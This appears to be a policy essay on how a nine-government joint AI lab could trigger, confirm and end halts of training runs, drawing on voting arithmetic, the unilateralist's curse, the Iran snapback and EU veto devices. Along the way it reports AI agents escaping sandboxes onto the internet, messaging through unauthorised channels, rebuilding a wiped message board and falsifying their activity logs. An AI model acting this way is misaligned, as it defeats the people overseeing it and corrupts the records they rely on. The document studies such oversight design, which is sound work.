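- **A halt** stops the activities named in the order and any other use of the same model with tools, including by agents already running. It leaves monitoring, security, saved copies and listed safety research in place. Models already released stay available unless the order names them.

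The trial with 20,000 officials is clearly a deployment under this clause, because the officials do real work and their number is 200 times the limit. Splitting the trial into 200 groups doesn't change this, since the lab counts the groups together. But the five governments have a reasonable complaint. Sealed tests can miss failures that appear in ordinary work, as OpenAI's internal trial showed, so under the clause the lab needs six votes to collect some useful evidence. The best answer is probably to let members approve a small trial, with a fixed end date and a second vote before it grows.

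The other case arises during a halt, when a model has escaped from its sandbox and the safety team wants to run it again, with tools, to find out how. The order forbids this unless the research is on the list, but nobody could have listed an investigation of an unknown fault. A general entry for attempts to reproduce a failure in a sealed environment would allow it. OpenAI's September pause shows why the lab would need such an entry. Before restarting, the company had agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws for it to repair.

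However, those agents also found ways out of their sandboxes and onto the live internet. Staff may be wrong to believe an environment is sealed, and they have particular reason to doubt it after an escape. Anthropic recommends running escape tests without internet access, and ideally inside a second sandbox. The clause should require both during a halt.

The team might then want to train the model a little further to test a repair, but members who opposed the halt would have a reason to call their next training run a repair. The clause could allow such training on a copy, with a small computing budget, if the lab has to delete the copy afterwards. The lab would learn whether the repair worked without keeping a better model.

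## Who can trigger a halt, and what happens next

The treaty could let any one of the nine members order a halt, or it could require two members or a majority of five. It could also give the power to the lab's own staff, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. Requiring fewer votes would stop more dangerous training runs, but also more safe ones.

Suppose the nine members review a training run once a month, and each has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm if the run is safe and a 40% chance of noticing the danger if it isn't. These invented figures are lower than the 30% and 70% used earlier for votes, because a government would probably want more evidence to raise an alarm than to vote no. If the members judge independently, the chance that nobody raises a false alarm is 0.95⁹, or 63%, so if any one member can halt training, a safe run will be stopped at 37% of reviews. The chance that all nine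 miss a real danger is 0.6⁹, or 1%.

| Members needed for a halt | Chance of stopping a safe run | Chance of stopping a dangerous run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 99% |
| 2 | 7% | 93% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 77% |
| 4 | 0.06% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.003% | 27% |

If a halt requires a majority, the lab almost never stops a safe run, but it misses nearly three-quarters of the dangers. Requiring two members instead of one removes about four-fifths of the false halts, but the lab then misses another 6% of the dangers.

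Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how much harm a halt does. If one review in a hundred concerns a dangerous run, and a halt prevents the danger, one member should be able to order a halt whenever missing a danger does more than about 490 times as much harm as a false halt. In the earlier example, a missed danger did 10,000 times as much harm as a four-day halt, so one member would be enough. If the halt lasted a year, the ratio would fall to 100, and two members should have to agree.

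Over twelve reviews of a safe run, a one-member trigger would cause an average of 4.4 false halts. At four days each, the lab would lose about 18 days a year, compared with a little over three under a two-member trigger. False halts become more likely as the lab grows. With 27 members, a one-member trigger would stop a safe run at 75% of reviews, and the lab would have to require four members to trigger a halt to bring that figure back below 7%.

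Letting any engineer trigger a halt gives that power to many more people. If each of 200 engineers had a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm in a given month, the lab would have an 18% chance of at least one false halt that month. With 1,000 engineers, the chance would be 63%. But the engineers work with the model every day and might notice a problem weeks before the governments' next review.

### When members share evidence

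The figures in the table depend on the nine governments judging each run independently. If they all adopt the conclusion of one shared report, and that report is as accurate as a single member, the lab stops 5% of safe runs and 40% of dangerous ones no matter how many votes a halt requires.

In a more realistic mixed case, members follow the shared report at half of the reviews and judge independently at the other half. A one-member trigger then stops 21% of safe runs and 69% of dangerous ones, while a two-member trigger stops 6% and 66%. Requiring a second member therefore lowers detection of dangerous runs by only three percentage points. A low threshold doesn't help when every member relies on the same misleading test, so members' evaluators would still need separate access to the model.

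Members also learn from reviewers who don't raise an alarm. Members raise alarms at 40% of dangerous reviews and 5% of safe ones, so one alarm multiplies the odds of danger by eight. Each member who reviews and raises no alarm lowers the odds by about a third. If eight members raise no alarm and one does, the odds of danger are a fifth of what they were before the review. A 1% chance of danger would fall to 0.2%.

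If one of nine members raises an alarm before the other eight have looked at the evidence, their silence isn't evidence of safety, and the alarm raises the chance of danger from 1% to about 7.5%. One member therefore has a much better case for stopping a run until the others have examined the evidence than for keeping it stopped afterwards. A lab could let one member order a short halt but require two to extend it.

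For this to work, members have to record their own conclusions before they see anyone else's. Otherwise a confident statement from the largest member could persuade the others to keep quiet, and their silence would look like eight separate findings.

### The unilateralist's curse

The problem with letting any one member act alone is called the unilateralist's curse, a term from *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). In the paper's example, twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide the risks are too great, but one judges that the benefits are larger and goes ahead. Even if all twenty want what is best for the world, the country with the most favourable estimate decides for everyone, and that estimate is probably too favourable.

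In one model, each agent estimates the value of an action with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action would do one unit of net harm and the errors have a standard deviation of one unit, a single agent would wrongly act 16% of the time. If nine agents can each act alone, at least one will do so 79% of the time.

This is a strong argument against letting any member publish a model's weights by itself, but it also applies to halts. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same problem arises when any member of a group can spoil a joint project, "with merely the sign reversed". The most pessimistic member then decides whether the project continues, so it stops too often. They cite vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example, although they accept that some vetoes reflect national interests more than honest disagreement.

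Halting and publishing differ mainly in how easily others can undo a mistake. The unilateralist's curse is milder when they can, but it doesn't disappear, because undoing a mistake still takes effort and the members may keep reversing one another. A four-day halt ordered by the most mistaken of nine governments wastes four days, whereas publication by that government could do permanent harm.

That difference shrinks the longer a halt lasts. If each halt ran until the next monthly review, false alarms alone would stop a safe run more than a third of the time. If restarting required the consent of the member that ordered the halt, the most pessimistic government could in effect ban the project. The difference also shrinks if even a short halt would let a rival overtake the lab permanently.

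Any pressures that already discourage governments from acting alone matter too. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not support their advice, because dissidents and whistleblowers have often been right. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought it wrong. They respond that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that if something else already discourages people from acting alone, the unilateralist's curse may bring the amount of such action closer to the right level. The forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats their concession about history as a reason to reject the argument.

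A government might well hesitate to halt a training run that a powerful ally wants. If each of the nine members acted on only half of its alarms, a rule that let any one member halt training would still catch 87% of the dangers, but a rule that required two would catch only 56%. The case for letting one member halt training therefore grows stronger as members become more reluctant. This reasoning gives little support to letting one member deploy alone, because competition and prestige already push governments to deploy. The reasoning also fails for a government whose voters dislike AI and would reward it for any halt.

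One remedy for the curse is for each member to discount its own judgement. In a version of the model where the action is as likely to be good as bad, each of two agents should act only if its estimate is at least 0.54 units above zero, and each of four only if its estimate is at least 1 unit above. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest a majority vote, which comes close to the best possible result in their five-agent example. It would do much worse in the nine-member lab, because members miss 60% of real dangers and raise false alarms only 5% of the time, whereas errors in the model are equally likely in either direction. The typical member would therefore raise no alarm about a dangerous run, and a majority vote would usually let it continue.

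### Launch polls, line-stop cords and stop-work authority

Some organisations already let one person stop everyone's work. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how controllers ask each station in turn whether to proceed before a rocket launch, and how one "no-go" holds the rocket. At Toyota, any worker who sees a fault can stop the production line by pulling the "andon cord", and nobody may punish the worker for it. Employees in construction and manufacturing, and on US offshore oil installations, have a similar power called stop-work authority.

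The launch poll differs from a halt right because it takes place before launch and every station must agree to proceed. In the joint lab, it would correspond to an approval threshold of nine. The andon cord is closer because it interrupts work already under way. But the person who pulls it is standing next to the fault and can usually show it to a supervisor within minutes. A finance ministry that has read an evaluation report is in a weaker position. The factory precedents therefore support giving a trigger to staff more than to governments.

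Stop-work programmes also vary in what they allow. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that in 1980 a US court protected workers' right to refuse a task if they reasonably fear death or serious injury. That right doesn't let one worker close the site.

There is little evidence on how these powers work in practice. Rosenbacke and colleagues give no figures on how often people use them, and they present the cases as illustrations and don't claim that the arrangements would transfer to AI. They also warn that a count of stops would be hard to interpret, since frequent stops could mean either that people are vigilant or that the work is badly run.

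Several cases suggest that people with the power to object often don't use it. At Tenerife airport in 1977, a junior officer doubted his captain but did not insist, and two airliners collided in the deadliest accident in aviation history. Airlines have responded to this problem by training junior crew to speak up. The Swiss financial regulator had concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that fear of retaliation has often deterred US government employees from using official channels for dissent, even at agencies that forbid retaliation.

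A joint lab should probably expect the same hesitation from its engineers and smaller member states. It could at least rehearse halts. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to halt that has never been used or tested "a claim, not a fact", and want outsiders to observe the tests.

### One halt from alarm to expiry

Suppose the nine-member lab adopts the two-stage rule, under which one member can order a four-day halt and two can extend it. An engineer notices that agents in a training run are messaging each other through a channel nobody set up. The times below are invented.

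| Stage | Who acts | Time after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The lab's duty officer alerts all nine governments | 10 minutes |
| Order | One government orders a halt and the duty officer carries it out | 1 hour |
| Confirmation | A team that doesn't work on the run checks that it has stopped | 2 hours |
| First review | Members examine the evidence and record their conclusions | 24 hours |
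| Expiry or extension | The halt lapses unless two members extend it | 4 days |

Staff can see a problem without recognising it. OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic from agents in May 2026 but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July, after the break-in at Hugging Face. A faster halt procedure would not have helped during those two months. The lab should therefore tell staff to report unusual activity before they know the cause.

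Once somebody reports a problem, the message has to reach people who can act. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, the system that US agencies use to send urgent intelligence to the President. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than one, and officials now hold drills in which they try to deliver a message in under ten minutes. A lab with nine governments would also need someone in each capital who is awake and authorised to decide.

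The duty officer should check only that the order is genuine and that the member has the right to give it. If the officer can also question whether the order is wise, arguing about it will delay the halt. Hastings-Woodhouse observes that pausing a training run is technically simple and that getting permission takes most of the time. The equipment can also fail, as it did in September 2026, when OpenAI's staff had to stop a run by hand.

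To confirm a halt, the checking team would need records that the agents couldn't alter, such as network traffic or the processors' electricity use, because agents in the July incident falsified their own activity logs. The team would also need to know which machines to check. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue for building the legal and technical means to halt frontier AI worldwide, and they list which computing to monitor after a halt as an open research question. Identifying the machines is easier inside a single lab, where staff can keep a list of every processor, but that list might not include an outside contractor's machines that hold a copy of the model.

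At the first review, the member that ordered the halt explains its reasons in writing, and every government gets the same access to the logs and the saved model. The review achieves little if the other eight members only read the first member's summary. If they cannot finish their own analysis in a day, they should say so, because an unfinished analysis is much weaker evidence of safety than a completed one that found no problem.

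After four days, extending the halt takes at least two members, so the numbers from the first table apply again. If the run is safe, there is a 30% chance that exactly one member raised an alarm and the halt lapses, and a 7% chance that two or more did and can extend it. If the run is dangerous, two or more members notice 93% of the time. Only one notices 6% of the time, and training then resumes unless tests during the halt have convinced another member. The lab would have to decide whether four days is long enough for those tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to let only an independent body extend an emergency stop. This would keep the decision away from governments with a stake in it, but the body would need its own access to the model.

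Restarting can also bring the problem back. When OpenAI wiped the message board its agents had been using and resumed its evaluations, the agents built a new one within days. Letting a halt expire does not fix its cause, so even then the halt should end with a written account of what the lab has changed.

### The Iran snapback

States have agreed to something like a one-member trigger before. In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the UK, the US and the European Union. The Security Council unanimously endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which provided for lifting UN sanctions on Iran. According to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), the sanctions would return automatically if Iran did not comply.

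The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions* explains how this "snapback" worked. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance", and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. Such a resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the UK and the US).

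A veto normally protects the existing situation, but in Iran's case it could guarantee a change. Britain, for example, could send the notification and then veto the resolution that would have stopped the sanctions from returning. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran, because the sanctions would return if the Security Council did nothing. Germany could also start the process but had no veto, so it would have needed a permanent member to veto the resolution, or the resolution to get fewer than nine votes.

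The first attempt to use the mechanism failed because of a dispute over who was entitled to use it. The US had left the deal in 2018, but in August 2020 it notified the Council that Iran was in breach, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named the US as a participant. Thirteen of the 15 Council members, including Britain and France, rejected this argument, and the Council's president declined to take the matter further. The US announced in September 2020 that the sanctions were back, but almost no other government agreed, and a new US administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

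Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism in August 2025, shortly before their right to restore sanctions was due to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October. On 19 September, a resolution to continue the relief won only four votes, so it failed without a veto. The sanctions returned on 27 September. An expiry date can therefore encourage members to use a right before they lose it, which a lab should consider before giving members a halt right for a fixed number of years.

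Russia and China never accepted the result. At a Council meeting in March 2026, their representatives said that nobody had validly activated the mechanism. Russia argued that the US had lost the right to activate it by leaving the deal, and that the three European states had lost it by violating the deal. In Russia and China's view, the sanctions ended for good in October 2025.

Russia and China have also obstructed enforcement. The Council's members have not agreed on a chair for the committee that supervises the sanctions. *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026) reports a new attempt to revive the committee on 10 September, a day after the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency voted to refer Iran to the Council. A week later, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the mandate for the panel of experts who would monitor the sanctions,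 although 11 members voted for it (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026). They had rejected eight candidates for the panel in April. Britain insists that the sanctions still bind every UN member, but the Council has no working body to check whether states obey them.

The snapback would be far too slow to stop a dangerous training run, because nothing changes during the first 30 days. But it suggests that a halt clause should specify in advance who can order a halt, and whether a member keeps that right after announcing its withdrawal or breaking the lab's rules. The clause should also specify who decides whether an order is valid, and require work to stay stopped until they decide.

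Unlike the Council, which has to persuade 193 countries to obey, a joint lab could switch off its own processors. But if the processors are in a member state that considers the halt order invalid, the other members may find it hard to confirm that the training run has stopped. They should appoint inspectors for fixed terms before training starts, so that no member can prevent an inspection by blocking a later vote.

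## How the European Union lets a minority slow or stop a majority

Only five named states have a veto in the Security Council, whereas the European Union has tried to protect any member that is about to lose a majority vote on something it cares about deeply. It has three ways to do this: an informal 1966 understanding called the Luxembourg compromise, a right to further discussion called the Ioannina mechanism, and emergency brakes in the EU treaties. All three apply before the EU adopts a decision, so they are closer to postponing a vote on a training run than to halting a run already under way.

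The Council of the European Union, made up of national ministers, adopts most laws by qualified majority. A proposal needs votes from at least 55% of member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Fondation Robert Schuman (2007) adds that a blocking minority must include at least four states, so three large countries cannot stop a proposal alone. Any 13 states can block a proposal, but a smaller group needs more than 35% of the population. In January 2026, for example, France, Ireland, Poland and Hungary opposed a trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur, but European Newsroom (2026) expected them to lose the vote. They met the four-state minimum but had only about 27% of the population.

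### The Luxembourg compromise

The founding treaty of the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, provided for majority voting in some policy areas from 1 January 1966. The French president, Charles de Gaulle, objected because he feared, among other things, that a majority might undo the common agricultural policy, which France had struggled to get its partners to accept. In July 1965 France recalled its representative from Brussels and left its chair in the Council empty for six months.

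*The Luxembourg Compromise (January 1966)*, from CVCE, a digital archive on European integration, describes the agreement that brought France back. When a majority decision affected "very important interests" of a member, the six governments would try, within a reasonable time, to find a solution all of them could accept. The text recorded their disagreement about what should happen if they failed. France wanted discussion to continue until everyone agreed, while the other five thought the treaty's majority rule should then apply. The text did not define a very important interest or name anyone to decide whether a member had one. A British minister later told parliament that the compromise was "not a legal document", according to Hansard (1982).

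A state that invoked the compromise therefore depended on other states to refuse to vote. In 1978 Britain objected to fisheries agreements with Sweden and the Faroes, and the German presidency did not call a vote. In 1982 Britain asked the agriculture ministers to postpone a vote on farm prices because it was unhappy with the Community's budget, but too few states supported it. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1986), others thought a member could invoke the compromise only over an interest directly related to the subject under discussion. The Belgian presidency held the vote, and Britain lost.

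CVCE (2006) gives the voting weights in the ten-member Community, where a proposal needed 45 of 63 votes, so 19 could block it. Britain had ten. France, which also had ten, and Ireland, which had three, declined to help. Denmark and Greece joined Britain in refusing to vote, but the three countries had only 18 votes between them, one too few to block the proposal.

Germany did better in June 1985, when the Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a 1.8% cut in the common prices of cereals and rapeseed. The German minister invoked the Luxembourg compromise, but the presidency called a vote anyway. Germany, Britain, Denmark, France, Greece and Ireland refused to take part, and the remaining states had only 22 votes, too few to adopt the cut. Hansard (1985) shows that the British minister thought the proposed prices sensible and regretted that the Council had not adopted them. He refused to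 vote because his government believed that no vote should take place once a member had declared a very important interest, and he wanted Britain to be able to use the same veto later.

The members of a joint lab might support one another's halts for the same reason. A government that thought a training run was safe could still vote to extend a pause, because it wanted the others to support its own halts later. The error-cost formula would then overstate how much evidence of danger those votes provide.

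After the 1985 veto, the Commission also had to work out how to manage the rapeseed and durum wheat markets, because the marketing year began on 1 July and the ministers had made no decision. When governments block each other, whoever handles daily operations may end up deciding. A halt clause should therefore define what the lab's director can do while the members are deadlocked.

#### Allies as judges

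Nobody had the authority to rule on whether an interest was important enough to justify blocking a vote, so other governments decided this by choosing whether to support the objecting state. In 2014 the British prime minister, David Cameron, explored whether he could use the Luxembourg compromise to stop Jean-Claude Juncker from becoming Commission president. The French president, François Hollande, replied that the choice of a president did not determine a country's future. *Not dead yet. Revisiting the 'Luxembourg Veto' and its Foundations* (2017) treats this as evidence that the commitment still existed but had limits. Several scholars think the compromise died in 1987, but the editorial describes later successes, such as in 1999, when Britain blocked a directive on artists' resale rights.

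This review is weak because those judging have interests of their own, but it did stop Britain from using farm prices as leverage over the budget.

According to the editorial, the veto survives because the EU has few ways to make an unwilling government carry out a decision. In 2015 a majority outvoted Hungary, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Romania to adopt a plan to relocate 160,000 refugees, but hardly any member state carried it out. A joint lab would depend less on its members to carry out decisions, since its own staff could start or stop a training run. But if the other members outvote the government that hosts the data centre on a safety question, they may still need its police, electricity grid and export licences.

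#### Its effect when nobody invoked it

Formal uses of the compromise are hard to count. Neither the British government nor the Council's secretariat kept formal records of them, according to Hansard (1999). In Hansard (1982), the minister Douglas Hurd says that since June 1979 objections from one or more members had led governments to put off many decisions they could have taken by majority. He could not separate the cases in which a state formally invoked the compromise from those in which everyone behaved as if it had.

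According to another CVCE text, the Council normally decided by unanimity from 1966 until 1985, even where the treaty did not require it. Members used the veto over minor matters, and the Commission became more hesitant about what it proposed. *Voting and vetoing*, in the trade magazine Commercial Motor, found no sign that governments reserved the veto for vital interests in transport policy.

The compromise is probably not the only reason ministers seek consensus. The Single European Act, a treaty that took effect in 1987, extended majority voting, and ministers began to use it regularly, but they still settle most questions by consensus. Öberg (2021), in *Exit, voice and consensus*, cites research finding that governments contest only 20 to 25% of the Council's legislative acts. Members that will have to work together for decades have reasons to avoid outvoting each other, whether or not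 anyone has a veto.

The number of halts in a joint lab would be a similarly poor measure of a halt right's effect. If the research director knows that one government will stop any run above a certain size, she may never propose such a run. The lab could record which proposals staff withdraw or shrink before a vote, and why, but staff who expect an objection might never write the proposal down.

### The Ioannina mechanism

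A minority too small to block a decision might still get more time. In 1994, as the EU prepared to admit new members, Britain wanted 23 votes in the Council to remain enough to block a proposal, while most other members insisted on 26 out of 87. Foreign ministers settled the argument in Ioannina, Greece. They agreed that if opponents of a proposal had at least 23 votes but fewer than 26, the Council would spend a "reasonable period" looking for a compromise (European Voice, 1995).

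Britain's prime minister, John Major, presented this as a binding obligation. In a statement in the John Major Archive, he said that if the others broke it, Britain could go to court or fall back on the Luxembourg compromise.

Britain used the mechanism in October 1995 against a plan to let governments compensate farmers for losses from currency movements. According to another report in European Voice (1995), the British minister was part of a minority with 24 votes. The Commission changed the plan so that it could end payments early if exchange rates recovered. Sweden then voted in favour, Britain abstained, and the ministers adopted the plan the same week. British officials called the change significant, but other officials said it was mainly cosmetic because the Commission would have prevented overpayment anyway.

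Later accounts contradict this one. DW's *The EU Treaty* (2007) mentions experts who knew of only one attempt to use the mechanism, which failed and concerned Portuguese sardines. In European Sources Online's *The reform treaty*, the German MEP Jo Leinen says that nobody had ever used it. The 1995 report is more convincing because it appeared in the week of the meeting and gives the vote count and the amendment.

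The present version comes from the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 13 December 2007* (2009). Between November 2014 and March 2017, opponents needed three-quarters of a blocking minority, by number of states or by population, to invoke it. Since April 2017 they have needed 55% of one. In today's EU that is eight states, or states with a little over 19% of the population. Germany has just under 19%, so it needs only one small partner. The four opponents of the Mercosur agreement would also have qualified.

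The opposing governments do not have to give a reason. Once they state their opposition, the Council must discuss the issue and do all in its power to find a satisfactory solution within a reasonable time, without missing any legal deadline. The decision doesn't define "reasonable time". When governments negotiated the text in 2007, Poland wanted two years. If the talks fail, the majority can still adopt the proposal.

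It is unclear whether any group of states has used the easier version in force since 2017. The editorial on the Luxembourg veto, published shortly before the change, described the mechanism as having little practical relevance. But the British government said in 2015 that it kept no central record of uses (Parallel Parliament's *EU Law* (2015)), so the lack of reported cases doesn't show there were none. Governments may also get the extra discussion without citing the rule.

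In the nine-member lab, the blocking minority is four, and 55% of four is 2.2, so three states could demand more discussion after a vote of six to three. This would be useful before a training run, since the three may have noticed a flaw in the safety case. During a run it could be useless, because the run would continue while the states talked, whereas a proposed law has no effect while ministers discuss it. The lab would need to suspend the run during the discussion and replace "a reasonable time" with a number of days. Three states could then halt a run temporarily, and six could still decide to resume it.

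### Emergency brakes in the treaties

The EU's newer devices are written into the treaties and let one state act alone. Three are in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 48 covers social security for people who work in another member state, while Articles 82(3) and 83(3) cover criminal procedure and the definition of serious crimes. A government can use one if it considers that a draft law would affect important aspects of its social security system or "fundamental aspects of its criminal justice system". The legislative procedure then stops, and the draft goes to the European Council, where the heads of government meet.

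According to EUR-Lex, the EU's online law library, the procedure can resume if the leaders resolve the objector's concerns within four months. Otherwise, the draft lapses or the Commission writes a new one. In criminal law, if the leaders disagree, at least nine states can still adopt the draft among themselves, without binding the objector, through a procedure called enhanced cooperation.

Under Article 48, the leaders can block a draft by doing nothing, so a time limit doesn't necessarily make a brake weak. Under the joint lab's two-stage rule, a halt lapses after four days unless two members extend it, so training restarts by default. A four-month limit on the European model would instead end the training run unless the leaders agreed to resume it.

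Under Article 31(2) of the Treaty on European Union, a state can prevent a vote on one of the few foreign policy decisions that the Council takes by majority if it cites "vital and stated reasons of national policy". The EU's foreign policy chief then looks for a solution the state can accept. If that fails, the Council can refer the matter by qualified majority to the European Council, which has to decide unanimously, so the state can still block the decision. The article sets no deadline for these steps.

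| Device | Who can use it | Ground | Equivalent in the nine-member lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg compromise | One state, if enough others refuse to vote | A very important interest | One state and three allies prevent approval for as long as they stay together |
| Ioannina mechanism | States with 55% of a blocking minority | None required | Three states get more discussion, after which six can approve |
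| Brake in criminal law | One state | Effect on fundamental aspects of its justice system | One state sends the proposal to heads of government for up to four months; a third of the members can then go ahead |
| Brake in foreign policy | One state | Vital and stated reasons of national policy | One state prevents the vote, and heads of government must then agree unanimously |

#### Why governments held back

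Öberg reviewed the criminal laws that the EU had adopted under Articles 82(2) and 83 by October 2021 and found that no government had used the emergency brake. Belgium had a good case for using it. It said a directive on suspects' access to a lawyer would infringe central principles of its criminal justice system, because its preliminary investigations are partly inquisitorial. The other members weakened the draft but kept the principle Belgium objected to, and Belgium abstained. Poland had similar complaints about a directive on legal aid and also abstained.

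He concludes that using the brake does a government more political damage than an ordinary veto, and that governments prefer to join a blocking minority. This supports the earlier worry that members of a joint lab would not always act when alarmed. A government can believe the conditions for a halt exist, tell the others, and still not order one. The comparison is imperfect because Belgium could hope for amendments over many months of negotiation and could adapt its courts afterwards. A government that fears a disaster next week has more reason to risk annoying its allies.

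An unused brake can still influence the outcome. Öberg finds only limited evidence that these brakes work as the informal veto observers expected before the Lisbon Treaty introduced them. The threat of deadlock may have weakened a rule on trials held in the defendant's absence, and opponents of a law on fraud against the EU won large concessions on value-added tax. But majorities often make such concessions to avoid a divided vote, so it is hard to say how much the brake contributed.

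#### Who checks the reason

A member needs a more specific reason to use the criminal-law brakes than it did under the Luxembourg compromise. But the treaty requires only that the member "considers" that a draft would affect its justice system, so the objector makes the first judgment itself. The Commission or another member would have to bring a case before the EU's Court of Justice to challenge that judgment. Öberg thinks the court could define which kinds of rule count as fundamental but could intervene only if a member manifestly misused the brake.

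Such a case would probably last longer than the four-month suspension. A joint lab would have the same problem if it relied on a court to review four-day halts. The court might eventually condemn a false reason for a halt, but only long after the halt had ended. A reviewer meant to limit halts has to be able to decide while the machines are stopped.

Requiring a state to explain its objection is easier to arrange. In 1985 Britain proposed that any government invoking the Luxembourg compromise would have to justify its claim fully and formally to the foreign ministers, "to discourage abuse" (Hansard (1985)). The proposal did not clearly give the ministers the power to reject that justification. Embarrassment might stop a government from raising a trivial objection, but not one that is popular at home.

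The current reform debate is mostly about decisions that still require unanimity, which any member can veto. Hungary has used its veto far more than any other member, according to Euronews (2026). EPRS (2023), a study from the European Parliament's research service, argues that majority voting in foreign policy would have helped the EU get past a veto over Hong Kong. If governments adopted majority voting there but kept the brake in Article 31(2), a determined state could still stop a decision, but it would first have to state a vital national reason. Öberg's findings suggest that this requirement might discourage weaker objections.

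Majorities can also exploit a vague condition. A second report by Euronews (2026) describes a dispute over an emergency clause that lets governments bypass the veto. Supporters consider it legitimate flexibility in a crisis. Critics say the clause never defines an emergency, so it is open to abuse, although the Court of Justice has yet to annul any use of it. A joint lab might want a clause that lets six members override a halt in an emergency, for example if a rival is about to take the lead. Unless the rules define an emergency and name someone to decide whether one exists, those six could override almost any halt.

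### Going ahead without the objector

Enhanced cooperation lets the majority proceed without forcing the objector to take part. Bottner (2022) counts at least five uses of the general procedure, including rules on divorce, a common patent and the European Public Prosecutor's Office. None of these shows how the procedure would work after an emergency brake, but they show that groups of states can apply common rules without the rest. Enhanced cooperation works because most of its effects stay inside the participating countries. If Belgium stays out of a criminal law, its courts can carry on as before.

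A brake is also less useful for bargaining, because an objector has little leverage to win a concession if nine others can proceed without it. A joint lab might therefore be tempted to let willing members continue a training run after one of them has ordered a halt.

Letting the other members continue a run under a separate agreement would defeat the purpose of a safety halt. Suppose Japan stops a run because it fears that the model could escape, and the other eight members continue it under such an agreement. An escaped model could attack Japanese hospitals as easily as German ones, so Japan would face the same danger as before. It might also lose its access to the logs and its evaluators' place in the lab. In MacAskill's plan, the members promise not to train very large models without the project's approval, so the eight would also need an exemption from that promise.

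In some cases, the other governments can go ahead without much harm to the one that objects. It may not want the lab's model to decide benefit claims in its own country, or it may refuse to pay for a new data centre. An online service available only in some countries is harder to classify, because a criminal in a participating country could use it to write malicious software that works everywhere.

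The treaty could therefore let a member opt out when the effects are mainly national, and reserve the right to halt for dangers that would reach members who had opted out. A government that disliked a model for commercial reasons would then have an incentive to call the model a shared danger, because opting out wouldn't stop its competitors from using it.

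## How a member could use a halt to gain advantage

A strategic halt is one that a member orders for a purpose other than the safety reason it gives. Suppose one of the nine governments stops a training run after the model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software. The other eight could not tell from the halt order whether that government fears the model or wants something from them.

### Four motives

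A member could offer to end a halt in return for money, more of the lab's computing time or a say in who gets the finished model. Using a power to block or stop something to extract a concession is called hold-up. A demand for cash would reveal the member's motive, but honest members may also ask for concessions. For example, a government that doubts the lab's tests might want 5% of the computing time so that its own evaluators can repeat them. That would reduce the danger, but it would also help the government's scientists learn how to build a frontier model.

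A member can also use a halt as leverage in a dispute unrelated to AI, such as one over tariffs or fishing. The member doesn't have to mention the dispute in the halt order, because its diplomats can raise it the same week. The timing is weak evidence of a hidden motive, because a government that has an open dispute with another member in half of all months will also have one during about half of the halts it calls in good faith.

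A government with its own AI programme may want a halt simply to delay the lab, in which case it has no reason to demand anything. MacAskill's restrictions on training outside the lab would limit what it gains from the delay. But it could still spend the month hiring engineers, or studying the logs and saved model that every member can examine after a halt. A government that distrusts the lab's safety work would also want a national programme, so having one isn't proof of bad faith.

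Lastly, a government that is behind in the polls could halt a training run and announce it to win votes. However, a government with honest reasons for a halt would probably announce it too, and voters' fears about a model may be justified.

Secret evidence makes it harder to judge whether a member is seeking a halt to gain advantage. A member might say its intelligence service has learned of a plan to steal the weights, but it cannot reveal the source. The other governments can't check this claim, and an honest member might also be unable to reveal its source.

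A halt reveals little about a member's motive, so what the other members conclude depends mostly on what they suspected beforehand. By the earlier figures for monthly reviews, an honest member raises an alarm at a little over 5% of reviews. Suppose the others see a 1% chance that a member has a strategic reason to halt this month, and that a member with such a reason always halts. If the member halts, the chance that the halt is strategic rises to 16%. If they had thought the chance was 10%, it would rise to about two-thirds.

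Strategic halts also make honest ones less believable. When every member is honest, one early alarm raises the chance of danger from 1% to 7.5%. With a 10% chance of a strategic motive, the same alarm raises the chance of danger only to about 3%.

### What a halt is worth

A simple bargaining model shows how much a member could charge. In it, a halt lasts *T* days and the other members together lose *c* a day. The halting member loses *h* a day because it too is waiting for the AI model, but it may also gain *g* a day from the halt.

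If the two sides reach a deal before the halt begins, the others avoid a loss of *Tc*. The halting member avoids a loss of *Th* and gives up a gain of *Tg*. The deal therefore creates a surplus of *T*(*c* + *h* − *g*), and an equal split leaves each side better off by half of that. The member is already better off by *T*(*h* − *g*) because there is no halt, so the payment has to supply only the rest:

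payment = *T*(*c* − *h* + *g*)/2

If *c* is €100 million, *h* is €10 million, *g* is zero and *T* is 30 days (all invented figures), the payment is €1.35 billion. The others lose €1.35 billion instead of €3 billion, and the member gains €1.35 billion instead of losing €300 million, so each side is €1.65 billion better off than with the halt.

The equal split is an assumption. The others would gain from paying anything below €3 billion, and the member would gain from accepting any payment, so the price depends on who bargains better.

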